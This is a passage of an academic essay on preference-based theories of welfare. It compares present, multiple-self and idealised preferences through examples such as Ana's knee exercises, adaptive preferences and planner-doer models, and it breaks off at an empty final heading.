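# Present, Multiple-Self and Idealised Preferences as Standards of Individual Welfare

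## Three answers to whose preferences count

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. It covers more than health, and philosophers distinguish it from moral worth. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, a gift to charity may be morally good and help those who receive it, but whether it was good for the giver remains an open question. Economists usually approach welfare through preferences, and hold that people do better the more they get of what they prefer. But people change their minds from one evening to the next, prefer things because of mistakes, and would often want something else if they knew more. Anyone who ties welfare to preferences therefore has to say which preferences count. They could be the person's present preferences, those of the different "selves" who choose at different times and in different moods,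 or those the person would have with better information and reasoning.

Preference theories are one of three families of welfare theory, in a classification that the philosopher Derek Parfit made standard in 1984. According to mental-state theories, welfare consists in having the right kind of experiences; hedonists, for instance, take it to be the balance of pleasure over pain. According to objective-list theories, certain things such as knowledge, friendship and health are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from 1974, shows how preference theories differ from mental-state theories. Someone plugged into the machine has the experience of writing a great novel but writes nothing. If she wanted to write the novel, and not merely to feel as if she had, then on a preference theory she has missed something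 that a hedonist cannot count directly. Preference theories and objective-list theories differ over a person who has no interest in friendship. A list theorist thinks friendship would still be good for him, and a preference theorist doubts it.

In the sense these theories need, a preference is a comparison. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) explains that if welfare were the number of desires a person had fulfilled, a new bicycle would benefit her as much as a good job, since each fulfils one desire. A ranking avoids this problem because she prefers the job without the bicycle to the bicycle without the job. A preference is satisfied when the preferred state of affairs comes about. The person need not feel satisfied, and on most versions she need not even find out.

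### Sign or substance, means or end

Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* traces how economists came to equate welfare with getting what one prefers. In 1920, A. C. Pigou held that welfare consists of states of consciousness, and he brought in desires because he needed something that money could measure. By 1977, John Harsanyi was treating a person's own wants and preferences as the ultimate criterion of what is good for that person. Philosophers call Pigou's view of preferences evidential, because it treats them as a sign of welfare, and Harsanyi's constitutive, because it treats satisfying them as what welfare is.

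Hausman and McPherson (2009) defend the evidential view in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*. They argue that welfare cannot simply be preference satisfaction, because false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. They think preferences are still reliable indicators of welfare when people are looking after their own interests and are good judges of them. Suppose a man prefers a medicine because he wrongly believes it will cure him. On the evidential view, his preference is poor evidence, and an observer can set it aside and look for better evidence. A constitutive theorist, who recognises no further fact about his welfare behind his preferences, must either find other preferences of his that outweigh this one or restrict which preferences count. But the evidential view seems to require some idea of what welfare is, in order to tell whether preferences are good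 evidence of it. Its defenders answer that common knowledge is enough, such as that health and enjoyment generally make lives better. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that such generalities give no guidance in the many cases where theories of welfare disagree.

A second distinction is between wanting something for itself and wanting it as a means. Heathwood's example is a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she has a ski trip planned. She cancels the trip, and then it snows, so she gets what she wanted but is no better off. Preference theorists usually respond by counting only what people want for its own sake, though Heathwood notes that this may exclude too much. A father who hopes for top marks on his son's report card may want them merely as a means, yet it still seems good for him when his son gets them.

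Many mistaken preferences rest on mistakes about means. Greaves and Lederman describe Ahmed, who wants to catch the seven o'clock train and prefers to leave home at six because he believes he has to. He could leave at half past six, and he would rather have the extra half hour at home. If he knew he could leave later, his preference would change without any change in what he cares about. Heathwood, by contrast, imagines someone who longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that they have developed a severe allergy to cherries. The longing is for the pie itself, so a rule that counts only what people want for its own sake would still count it.

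### The standards defined

Fumagalli sorts preference theories into three kinds. On *actual* preference theories, welfare consists in satisfying people's present preferences, meaning what they want or reveal in the choice situation under study, without correction. On *informed* theories, the preferences that count are those a person can form from accurate information and careful judgement about the options and circumstances. On *ideal* theories, they are the preferences the person would have with complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning, a formula Fumagalli takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler. Informed and fully informed preferences are both idealised preferences, which some writers call enlightened preferences, though the fully informed standard is more demanding.

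Both idealised forms require preferences to be informed and consistent. The usual example of consistency is transitivity. Someone who prefers ice cream to pie and pie to cake should not prefer cake to ice cream, because the three desserts cannot be ranked in a circle by how good they are for her. Ideal theories require a person to meet both conditions in full. Informed theories allow them to be met to different degrees, and how much a person has to know may depend on who is choosing and what is at stake. Informed preferences are also defined as ones that the actual person is *able to form*, perhaps after an hour with a good doctor, whereas fully informed preferences belong to someone with a mind that no human being has. Fumagalli defends informed theories and regards the ideal ones as an untenable extreme.

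Multiple-self preferences do not fit into Fumagalli's division, which grades a preference by the information and consistency behind it. They concern which of a person's points of view the preference comes from. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *The view from Manywhere*, define this idea precisely. They call *M* the set of all features of a choice situation that influence what a person chooses, and *R* the set of all features that bear on which option is better for the person. The context consists of the features in *M* that are not in *R*. Economists often call such a feature a frame. A diner at a buffet may pick a cake partly for its size, which matters to him, and partly because the owner has placed it in front of the other desserts, which does not. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev then treat the person as a collection of selves, one for each context in which he might choose. They caution that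 the theorist decides which features belong in *R*, and that the diner might not agree.

Two of a person's selves may disagree because one lacks a fact, or they may disagree even when they share every relevant fact. The second possibility is a problem for idealisation, which many economists hoped would leave each person with a single ranking. *Permissible preference purification* (2023) discusses the criticism that even a person's "true" preferences at least sometimes depend on context. If the critics are right, one person might have several idealised selves too.

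### Ana's knee

Ana has a painful knee, and a physiotherapist has given her a set of exercises. On Monday she plans to do them on Tuesday evening, but when the time comes she watches a film instead. She doesn't know about a certain type of brace on either day. Suppose that a fully informed Ana, who knew how her knee would respond to every treatment and what living with each would be like, would choose the brace and drop the exercises.

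Judged by her present preferences, Ana does well on Tuesday evening, provided that her choice of the film reveals what she then prefers. Judged by her preferences on Monday, she would have done better to spend the evening on exercises. The present-preference standard gives no reason to treat either answer as a mistake, since each matches what she wanted at the time. An economist might suspect present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, but calling it a bias assumes that her Monday preference is the correct one.

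If Monday's Ana and Tuesday's Ana are two selves with different preferences, nobody can say what is good for her until someone decides which set has the authority to settle conflicts between them. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, go through the obvious rules and find all of them arbitrary as they stand. One rule gives authority to whichever self is choosing now, which on Tuesday means the film. Another gives it to the earliest self, provided she takes responsibility for what follows, and that means the exercises. A third follows the majority, but the result depends on which moments are counted, since Ana on Wednesday morning, wincing on the stairs, may well side with Monday's self. A fourth gives more weight to the self best placed to judge, perhaps the calm one or the mature one, but then somebody has to say who that is.

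The modest form of idealisation yields an answer only once we specify what "accurate information" includes. Suppose Ana has accurate information about her two actual options, so she knows how much one missed session will set back her knee and how much she will enjoy the film. She might then prefer the exercises, or she might decide that one evening makes little difference and prefer the film. If being informed also includes knowing what other treatments exist, she might prefer the brace. Each of these preferences counts as informed on some reasonable reading of the term.

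In the story, Ana would choose the brace as her treatment if she were fully informed, but it is not obvious what this implies for Tuesday evening. The fully informed Ana would have her brace by now and could watch the film without worrying. The actual Ana has no brace, so she may do better to exercise that evening. Many theorists therefore ask what the idealised person, acting as an ideal advisor, would want the actual person to do.

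The story contains two kinds of disagreement. Both of the real Anas disagree with the fully informed Ana about means. Ana wants to do the exercises so that her knee will not hurt, just as Ahmed wanted to leave at six to catch his train, so a fact about braces can change her mind without changing anything she cares about for its own sake. The disagreement between Monday's Ana and Tuesday's Ana need not involve a missing fact. She may know exactly what the exercises would do for her and what the film would be like, and still weigh a pleasant evening against a better knee differently on the two days, so more information will not necessarily resolve the disagreement.

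### What depends on the answer

On Monday, Ana could ask a friend to come round on Tuesday and exercise with her, so that it would be awkward to back out. If her Monday preferences count, this is prudent. If her Tuesday preferences count, she is arranging a worse evening for herself. If only the preferences she would have with full information count, she would do better to spend Monday finding out about treatments.

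Governments also face this question in cost-benefit analysis, where officials commonly measure a policy's welfare effects by how far it satisfies preferences, which they infer from what people are willing to pay. A health service might want to know what a weekly exercise class is worth to people like Ana. She might offer a good sum on Monday, very little on Tuesday evening, and nothing once she had heard about the brace, but the analyst has to use some figure. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, find no consensus on how to infer welfare from conflicting choices, and they argue that theorists should openly state the values they rely on. Even if theorists agreed on what is good for Ana, they would still have to decide what anyone may do about it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a person can hold a very demanding view of what makes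 a life go well and also believe that nobody should interfere with how others live.

Developers who build AI systems to act for people have to make the same choice, if only by default. Suppose Ana has an AI assistant that keeps her calendar, runs her television and can book medical appointments. At eight on Tuesday evening she asks for the film. An assistant designed around her present preferences would start it. One designed around Monday's plan would remind her of the exercises first, or even hold the film back until she had done them. One designed around the preferences she would have if fully informed would have to look into other treatments and perhaps propose an appointment about a brace, based on an estimate of a preference she has never expressed.

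## Present preferences: taking people as they are

On Tuesday evening Ana wants the film, and many people would say that the film is therefore what is good for her that evening. The usual starting point for this view is Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, which judges what is good for a person by that person's own wants. He defended it against two rival kinds of utilitarian in an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). Against hedonists, who think people always seek their own pleasure, he argued that someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants the friend to be pleased. G. E. Moore thought that what matters is having mental states of special worth, such as those involved in philosophy and friendship, but Harsanyi saw no way to prove that people who want other things ought to want these. De Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*,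 rejects the principle as a basis for morality but describes it as still immensely influential in welfare economics.

Preference autonomy settles whose preferences count, but not whether to correct them. Harsanyi himself replaced people's actual preferences with corrected ones, which he called their true preferences, because he thought it absurd to treat utterly unreasonable wants like reasonable ones. Anyone who wants to leave preferences uncorrected therefore needs reasons beyond preference autonomy.

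Some of these reasons are political. Economists since Vilfredo Pareto have mostly judged interventions in markets by people's own preferences rather than by what a planner thinks is good for them, as Woodford (2017) explains in *Individualistic Welfare Analysis in the Age of Behavioral Science*. The related doctrine of consumer sovereignty holds that what buyers want should decide what an economy produces. Thoma (2020) discusses this anti-paternalist ideal alongside the social contract tradition. In that tradition, the rules people live under must be justifiable to each of them, and it is hard to justify a rule to someone by citing preferences she doesn't have.

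John Rawls imagines a talented man who wants only to count blades of grass. Most people think he is wasting his life, but stopping him would probably make him worse off. If only his present preferences count, nobody can overrule him by claiming to know what he would want if he were wiser. But this argument supports limits on government better than it supports defining welfare by present preferences.

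### Reading preferences from choices

The other main attraction of present preferences is that economists can measure them. Paul Samuelson introduced the method, known as revealed preference, in 1938. Suppose a shopper with £10 buys basket A when she could have bought basket B for £9. Her purchase reveals a preference for A. If prices change and she then buys B when she could still afford A, no single strict ranking of the baskets fits both purchases. If a shopper's choices contain no such conflicts, economists can assign each basket a number, called its utility, so that she always buys the affordable basket with the highest number. These numbers summarise her choices and need not measure any feeling.

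Two further assumptions turn this record of purchases into a measure of welfare: people choose only what they prefer, and getting what they prefer makes them better off. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, describes these as the received view in welfare economics. Together they imply that a person benefits whenever she gets what she chooses. Fanciullo suspects that ease of measurement may be the only reason to accept this. People sometimes act purely out of duty, and sometimes they prefer to suffer a harm so that someone else escapes it.

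In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defend revealed preference by limiting what economists use it to claim. They were responding to researchers who hoped that psychology and brain scans would show what really makes people better off. They argue that if a theory inspired by psychology predicts different choices from the standard theory, economists can test it by looking at choices, and if it predicts the same choices, economists don't need the psychology. On their view, when an economist says that an option is better for someone, this means only that the person would choose it. They leave the question of what would make the person happier to therapists.

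This view stipulates how economists should use the word "welfare", so a person who chooses badly is not a counterexample to it. But a simple machine could choose among options with perfect consistency, and if choices were all that mattered to welfare, the machine would be maximising its own. To say that the machine has no welfare, or that Ana does, an economist has to appeal to something besides choices. Gul and Pesendorfer can decline to do so, but then their welfare figures don't measure how well anyone's life is going.

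Choices can also mislead when choosing is itself pleasant or unpleasant. Someone asked to divide £10 with a stranger might give away half out of guilt and wish that nobody had asked. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) applied their own method to standard experiments on how people treat others. They found that ordinary revealed-preference methods mismeasure welfare in these experiments because what people prefer depends on which options are on offer.

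### Petrol, sweethearts and pineapple

Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle that he believes contains gin but that actually contains petrol. His choice reveals a preference for drinking what is in the bottle, even though drinking it would be very bad for him. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage will be unhappy. People can also fail to want what would be good for them, as in Sobel's example of a man who has no desire to eat pineapple but would love it if he tried it. Sobel takes such cases to show that informed desires are a better guide to a person's good than actual ones.

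In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) tries to defend the view that welfare consists in satisfying actual desires. He sets out the objection to this view as an argument with two premises. The first is that some desires are defective, meaning that satisfying them does not make the person better off. The second is that if welfare consists in satisfying actual desires, no desire is defective. It follows that welfare does not consist in satisfying actual desires.

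His answer depends on stating the theory exactly. Like most preference theorists, he counts only intrinsic desires, those for something for its own sake. Each one adds its intensity to the person's welfare if it is satisfied and subtracts its intensity if it is frustrated. The welfare in a whole life is the sum:

welfare = (total intensity of satisfied desires) − (total intensity of frustrated desires)

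The person must also still want the thing while he has it. If he wants fame today but gets it tomorrow, when he no longer cares about it, the fame does not add to his welfare.

Heathwood then considers a thirsty man who doesn't know that the river beside him is polluted. Suppose his desire to quench his thirst has an intensity of 5, and the illness from drinking would frustrate desires with a total intensity of 40. If he drinks, these desires contribute 5 − 40 = −35 to his welfare. If he doesn't, they contribute −5. The theory therefore rightly implies that drinking is worse for him overall, without correcting any of his desires. If "defective" means bad overall, the second premise is false, because the theory allows for defective desires.

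If "defective" means bad in itself, Heathwood rejects the first premise. He compares the two lives only up to a few minutes after the drink, before any illness begins. The man is still parched in the life where he doesn't drink, so up to that point he is better off having drunk. Quenching his thirst was good in itself and harmful only because of what followed. The objection needs both premises to be true in the same sense of "defective", and Heathwood argues that they never are.

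The same reasoning applies to the petrol and sweetheart cases. The man wants the contents of the bottle only as a means to a gin and tonic, so drinking the petrol satisfies no intrinsic desire, and the sickness then frustrates many. If the petrol kills him, he also loses all the satisfactions the rest of his life would have brought. The bride may want the marriage for its own sake, in which case her wedding day does add to her welfare. But years of frustration will outweigh that gain, and if she stops wanting to be married to this man, the marriage stops adding anything.

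This is a good reply for a theory of welfare, but it does little to help an economist infer welfare from choices. Heathwood corrects nobody's desires, but he counts all the desires in a person's life, and together they can outweigh the one she is acting on now. Someone who saw only the man reaching for the bottle would still conclude that he was about to benefit. To apply Heathwood's theory, an observer would have to forecast what the man will want tomorrow, when he is ill, which requires the same kind of information about consequences as the idealised standards.

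The pineapple case involves no desire that could be dismissed as a means or outweighed, so it needs a different reply. Adding up desires over a lifetime can still give the right answer. Once the man tries pineapple, he will want it while he is eating it, so a life with pineapple contains satisfactions that a life without it lacks. Heathwood makes a similar argument about twins, one of whom likes Muzak and the other Mozart. The Mozart lover may well be better off, because he is less likely to get bored with his music and his desires may be more intense.

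Counting newly created desires in this way has an awkward result, which Parfit illustrated with an imaginary drug. The drug gives no pleasure, but whoever takes it wakes every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, and Parfit promises an endless free supply. If each satisfied desire adds to welfare, the addict gains every morning, just as the other man gains from his pineapple, yet few people would accept Parfit's offer.

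### Sour grapes

Heathwood adds that cultivating refined tastes isn't always worthwhile. Someone who will never be able to afford concert tickets is probably better off continuing to like Muzak. This is sensible advice for someone with little money, but it shows why the theory has trouble with people who learn to want only what they can get.

Jon Elster's chapter in the collection edited by Sen and Williams takes its title, *Sour grapes*, from the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. If welfare is the satisfaction of his preferences, the fox loses nothing by going without. But he thinks the grapes are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Elster calls such preferences adaptive.

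Elster does not count every change of taste as adaptation. When people change their minds because they have learned more about their options, going back to their old situation will not by itself restore their old preferences, whereas adapted preferences can revert. Elster also thinks people can train themselves to want less, as the Stoics recommended, without losing their freedom, because they do it deliberately. Adaptation happens without the person noticing, as a way to relieve frustration. As a rough test for adaptation, he proposes that a change in a person's options may affect how strongly she prefers one thing to another but should not reverse her ranking. A fox who preferred raspberries to strawberries should still do so after giving up on grapes.

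One of Elster's examples is a finding that American soldiers in the 1940s were more frustrated about promotion in the services where their chances of it were better. The sociologist Robert Merton thought the better chances had raised the soldiers' hopes too high. Elster suggests that soldiers with poor prospects may instead have adapted to them, while real opportunities released the others from adaptation. If Elster is right, a measure based on how far people get what they want would count better opportunities as a loss.

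The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes harsher cases, such as that of Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala. Women there earned less than men and had no prospect of promotion, and Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. Sen and Williams similarly argue that people living under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom. If we judge an unjust arrangement by such preferences, it can look harmless because it has lasted long enough for people to get used to it.

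Harriet Baber, a philosopher who defends preference theories, replies that many of these people have not changed their preferences. They make the best of bad options and would take something better if they could get it. If Jayamma would accept equal pay when offered it, then she prefers equal pay, and a preference theory can count her as badly off without it. This is a strong answer for people who have merely resigned themselves. Baber adds that people who have acquired a taste for their poor conditions are usually better off getting what they now want. Giving such a person what she wants may be the right way to treat her today, but it doesn't show that her life is going well. Heathwood can explain why drinking petrol is bad for a person, but he concedes in his survey of the desire theory that the theory may be unable to explain what is wrong in her case.

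More information may not help either. Elster considers a farm labourer who doesn't want to move to the city, where wages are higher. Sen had argued that such reluctance may fade after the move. If it faded because the labourer learned what city life has to offer, his informed preference would be for the city. But he might simply get used to wherever he lived, preferring the city when there and the countryside when back on the farm. Then his preferences would not show which life was better for him, even though he knew both well.

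### The stranger on the train

Some desires seem to have nothing to do with the welfare of the person who has them. In another of Parfit's examples, a traveller meets a stranger with a disease that people believe to be fatal, feels sympathy, and strongly wants the stranger to be cured. They never meet again, and when the stranger recovers years later, the traveller never hears of it. The traveller got what he wanted, but it is hard to believe that his life went better as a result. Heathwood defends the simple actual-desire theory against every charge of defective desire, but he finds this case so troubling that he calls the theory probably false.

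Idealising the traveller's preferences does not remove the difficulty, because his desire is not based on a mistake. If he knew everything about the stranger's illness, he might want the cure even more.

Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires for things that could not happen unless the person existed at the time. This excludes the stranger's cure, but it also excludes a football fan's desire for her team to win, and her team's victory does seem good for her. Heathwood has favoured counting a satisfied desire only if the person is aware that she has got what she wanted. The traveller then gains nothing unless he hears the news. But this proposal also implies that a husband's affair does not harm his wife if she never discovers it, and many people think it does.

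Self-sacrifice raises a related problem. As Overvold pointed out, to sacrifice oneself is to act knowingly and voluntarily against one's own interests. A person who does this is doing what she most wants to do, and if she is well informed, full information gives her no reason to change her mind. A theory that equates her good with whatever she most wants, even with full information, therefore makes self-sacrifice impossible. Fanciullo makes the same point about perfectly rational preferences, since a perfectly rational person might still choose to suffer in someone else's place.

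Adding up desires over a lifetime can explain why a large sacrifice is bad for the person who chooses it. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) describes a man who diverts a runaway trolley onto himself to save five others. He does what he most wants, but he loses every satisfaction he would have had later. Small sacrifices are harder to explain. Suppose two friends both crave the last slice of pizza, and one of them pretends to be full. She goes on craving it all evening but never regrets giving it up. She has done what she most wanted and is no worse off later, yet she seems to have given up something good for her.

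Heathwood's solution is to distinguish two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, so she wanted her friend to have the slice. In the other sense, people want what genuinely attracts them, and the pizza attracted her. If only genuine attraction counts towards welfare, she made a sacrifice. Had she been delighted to see her friend eat it, she might have lost nothing. The distinction also deals with Parfit's drug, if the addict feels driven to take it but finds nothing appealing in it. It does not help with the stranger on the train, because the traveller's wish was heartfelt.

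Economists can't easily measure genuine attraction, because people often choose things that don't attract them. Heathwood replies that ease of measurement is not evidence that a theory of welfare is true. Fanciullo applies the distinction between choosing something and being attracted to it to an example of Hausman's, in which Jill drinks water with dinner because she has promised her husband to stay sober. An economist who knew only what she drank could not tell whether she had kept a promise or had not felt like wine.

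## When one person's choices conflict

Jill made only one choice when she drank water, though an economist might misread her motive. Other people choose one thing in advance and the opposite when the time comes, as Ana did with her exercises. *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) measured how often this happens with free snacks. The researchers approached people at work in Amsterdam, in banks, shops, a hospital and elsewhere, and asked each to choose a snack for delivery in a week. The options were fruit (an apple or a banana) and less healthy snacks such as Mars bars and crisps. A week later the researchers returned at the promised hour and, without mentioning the earlier choice, asked what each person would like right away. When people asked if the researchers knew their first choice, the researchers said no and showed them a list containing only names.

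About half of the 200 participants had asked for fruit in advance. On the day, about seven in ten of them took an unhealthy snack instead, while about one in twenty of the others switched to fruit.

Some of the visits took place just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, so that Read and van Leeuwen could compare full people with hungry ones. Among those due to receive their snack after lunch, 26 per cent of those who chose while full asked for an unhealthy one, compared with 44 per cent of those who chose while hungry. The hungry people were choosing for a time when they would no longer be hungry, so they seem to have predicted poorly what they would want. The behavioural economist George Loewenstein calls this an empathy gap between a person's present and future selves.

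Poor forecasts cannot explain most of the switching, though. Among people who were full on both occasions, 62 per cent of those who had asked for fruit changed their minds. Among people who were hungry both times, the figure was 82 per cent, although only 11 people in that group had asked for fruit. All of them could have predicted what they would want next week by noticing what they already wanted. Read and van Leeuwen compare them with smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know how strong the craving is, but they expect their future selves to show the self-control they will not exercise today.

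A person may reverse a choice even though her preferences have not changed. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, describe models in which someone has the same preferences all week but is tempted by chocolate only when it is in front of her. They call the pattern "present focus" rather than "present bias" because "bias" implies a judgement.

### A planner and a series of doers

Economists often model such conflicts by dividing the person into parts. Embrey (2019), in *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling*, dates the first economic model of this kind to a 1981 paper by Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) discussed it among Thaler's contributions when he won the Nobel prize in economics. In an earlier draft, Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, describe a person as an organisation with one planner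 and a new "doer" for each period of life. Each doer controls what the person does in that period and cares only about enjoying it. The planner controls nothing directly but cares about the enjoyment of all the doers. If doer *t* gets enjoyment *Z*ₜ from what the person consumes in period *t*, the planner wants to make

*V*(*Z*₁, *Z*₂, …, *Z*ₜ, …)

as high as possible without spending more than the person's lifetime income. The first doer, left alone, would borrow against all of that income and spend it at once.

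The planner can restrain the doers with rules or with guilt. Rules include a ban on borrowing, or an annuity that gives each doer a fixed sum. Guilt makes overspending less appealing, but it also makes the doers enjoy whatever they do spend less. She therefore adds guilt only until a little more would hurt the present doer as much as it helped the later ones. Rules avoid this loss, but they are less flexible and often need someone else to enforce them, as Ulysses needed his sailors to tie him to the mast. Shefrin and Thaler think this need for outside enforcement explains Christmas clubs, savings schemes that for many years paid no interest. The clubs look worse in every way than an ordinary savings account, except to customers who want help in not spending the money.

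In this model, Ana's doer chooses the film on Tuesday because it feels only the discomfort of exercising. When Ana asks a friend to come round, she imposes a rule. If she relies on guilt instead and watches the film anyway, she enjoys it less.

The other standard model has no planner. Strack and Taubinsky trace it to Robert Strotz, who in 1955 asked whether a person free to reconsider a plan would stick to it. Strotz's idea was that people who do not discount the future at a constant rate will often revise their plans. The usual formula for this is

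*U*ₜ = *u*ₜ + *β*(*δu*ₜ₊₁ + *δ*²*u*ₜ₊₂ + *δ*³*u*ₜ₊₃ + …)

*u*ₜ is the enjoyment a person gets on day *t*, and *U*ₜ is how she values the whole stream of enjoyment from that day on. *δ* measures ordinary patience. If it is 0.9, each extra day of delay reduces the value of a pleasure by a tenth. *β* measures present bias and applies once to all future enjoyment. If it is 1, the person has no present bias. Ericson and Laibson note that economists first used the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next, and only later applied it to a single person.

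### Ana's evening in numbers

Suppose that exercising on Tuesday costs Ana 6 units of enjoyment compared with watching the film, and that she expects it to bring her 8 units on Wednesday, when her knee will hurt less. Her *β* is 0.5 and her *δ* is 1, so she gives everything in the future half weight, however far off it is. The value of exercising, compared with watching the film, is then:

- on Monday, when both the cost and the gain are still ahead: 0.5 × (−6 + 8) = +1
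- on Tuesday, when the cost is immediate: −6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2
- on Wednesday, when the effort is over: +8
- on Tuesday, if she had no present bias: −6 + 8 = +2

Ana reverses her plan because the burden of the exercises is more than half the gain but less than the whole gain. If the burden had been only 3, she would have done them on Tuesday, and if it had been 9, she would never have planned them.

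Ordinary impatience does not cause reversals. Suppose Ana had no present bias but a *δ* of 0.7. On Tuesday she would value the exercises at −6 + 0.7 × 8 = −0.4. On Monday she would multiply that figure by 0.7, which leaves it negative, so she would not make the plan.

Economists have proposed several criteria for judging a person's welfare when her choices conflict. With Ana's numbers (*β* = 0.5, *δ* = 1), they give these results:

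| Criterion | Test | Result for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous choice | Does she ever choose the film when she could exercise, or the reverse? | She does both, so no ranking |
| Unanimity among selves | Do all her selves favour the same option? | Monday +1, Tuesday −2, Wednesday +8, so no ranking |
| Earliest self | Does Monday's self favour the exercises? | Yes (+1), so exercise |
| Long-run or planner's view | Are the exercises worth doing with *β* set to 1? | Yes (+2), so exercise |
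| Compensation between selves | Could the selves who gain pay the one who loses and still gain? | Yes, if Wednesday's self can pay, so exercise |
| Sum of the selves' values | Do the values add up to more than zero? | −1 for Monday and Tuesday, +7 with Wednesday |

### The criteria that give no ranking

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed the unambiguous-choice criterion, under which *x* is better for a person than *y* only if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available. They hold that choices deserve respect simply because they are choices, and they do not look for the goals behind them. They treat the time of choosing as an ancillary condition, their term for a frame. On Monday Ana would choose the exercises if she could commit herself to them, but on Tuesday she chooses the film, so the criterion ranks neither above the other.

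Bernheim and Rangel conclude that anyone who wants guidance from Ana's choices has to accept that they conflict. An economist could try to remove the conflict by treating "the film, chosen by Ana on Monday" and "the film, chosen by Ana on Tuesday" as different goods. But if an adviser then had to choose for her, the options would be "the film, chosen by an adviser" and "the exercises, chosen by an adviser", and none of Ana's own choices would bear on them.

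The criterion can still rank other options. If, on both Monday and Tuesday, Ana would rather exercise or watch the film than clean the oven, the criterion ranks cleaning the oven below both. Bernheim and Rangel prove, under weak assumptions, that such rankings are never circular. They also prove that no criterion can make finer distinctions without sometimes overruling what the person chose. But a single contrary choice removes a ranking. Ferreira notes in *Which choices merit deference?* that the criterion therefore tends to rank fewer options as economists observe more choices.

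Unanimity also gives no ranking for Ana, though it counts the preferences of more selves. Wednesday's Ana cannot choose what happens on Tuesday evening, but she has a stake in it. *Internalities and Paternalism* (Rasmusen 2012) gives a case in which all of a person's selves favour a change. A young man wants to leave some money for his old age, but he saves nothing because he knows he would spend it all in middle age. If something stopped him from spending it all then, he would save. His young self would get what he wanted, and his middle-aged and old selves would both have more to spend.

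To get more rankings, Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to "prune" the record by leaving out choices that are a poor guide to welfare. If they leave out Tuesday's choice, the exercises count as better for Ana, and if they leave out Monday's, the film counts as better. In an example of theirs that Rasmusen quotes, American visitors to London look left, step into the road and get hit by traffic coming from the right. Nobody supposes the visitors wanted to be hit, so it is reasonable to discard their choice. A similar argument might justify discarding the requests of the hungry workers in Amsterdam, who misjudged what they would want after lunch. It doesn't justify discarding Tuesday's choice, because Ana understands her situation, including what the exercises would do for her knee.

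### Paying Tuesday's Ana

Rasmusen's compensation test comes from the economics of public policy, where it is known as the Kaldor–Hicks criterion. A change passes if the people who gain from it could pay the people who lose enough to leave nobody worse off, whether or not they actually pay. Rasmusen applies the test to the successive selves of one person.

Suppose that a pound gives Ana one unit of enjoyment on whatever day she spends it, and that Wednesday's Ana could give *P* pounds to Tuesday's Ana in return for exercising. Tuesday's Ana would then value the exercises at

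−6 + *P* + 0.5 × (8 − *P*) = −2 + 0.5*P*

Tuesday's Ana breaks even when *P* is 4. Each pound is worth only half a unit to her because she cares somewhat about Wednesday's Ana having one pound less. If the payment is 5, Tuesday's Ana gains 0.5, Wednesday's gains 3 and Monday's still gains 1, so the exercises pass the test.

This result depends on Ana's finances. In Rasmusen's main model, the person cannot borrow. If Ana could borrow freely, then with these numbers she would already have spent Wednesday's money on Monday, and Wednesday's Ana would have nothing to offer. Monday's Ana would have to pay instead. Tuesday's Ana would ask for 2 units, and at that price Monday's Ana only breaks even: −2 + 0.5 × (2 − 6 + 8) = 0. If the exercises were even slightly more unpleasant, they would fail the test. The result also changes if Ana saves. If Tuesday's Ana were already putting money aside for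 Wednesday, she would have no use for a payment out of Wednesday's money, since she could have spent that money herself and decided not to. It is hard to believe that whether exercise is good for Ana depends on whether she can borrow or is already saving.

The test does not require a reversal either. Take the impatient Ana with no present bias and a *δ* of 0.7, who does not want to exercise on Monday or on Tuesday. If Wednesday's Ana gave Tuesday's Ana 2 units, Tuesday's Ana would value the exercises at −6 + 2 + 0.7 × 6 = +0.2. Wednesday's Ana would still gain 6, and Monday's Ana would gain a little too. The exercises therefore pass, even though Ana never wanted to do them before the effort was behind her. Rasmusen similarly concludes that the test can support a smoking ban even for smokers whose plans are consistent. Anyone who turned to multiple selves to respect what a person wants may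 see this as a reason to reject the test.

Adding up the selves' values is worse. For Monday and Tuesday the total is +1 − 2 = −1, which favours the film. If Ana had made her plan on Saturday, Saturday's and Sunday's selves would each add +1, and the total would be +1, which favours the exercises. Ana could make exercise good for her just by planning it earlier, because each self's value includes the same effort on Tuesday and the same relief on Wednesday, and every additional self counts them again.

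An economist can avoid this by adding up Ana's experiences instead of her selves' opinions of them. The effort counts as −6 and the relief as +8, so the total is +2, the same as on the planner's view. But this method gives a unit of enjoyment the same weight whenever it comes, and Ana disagrees with that weighting on Tuesday evening.

### Should the planner win?

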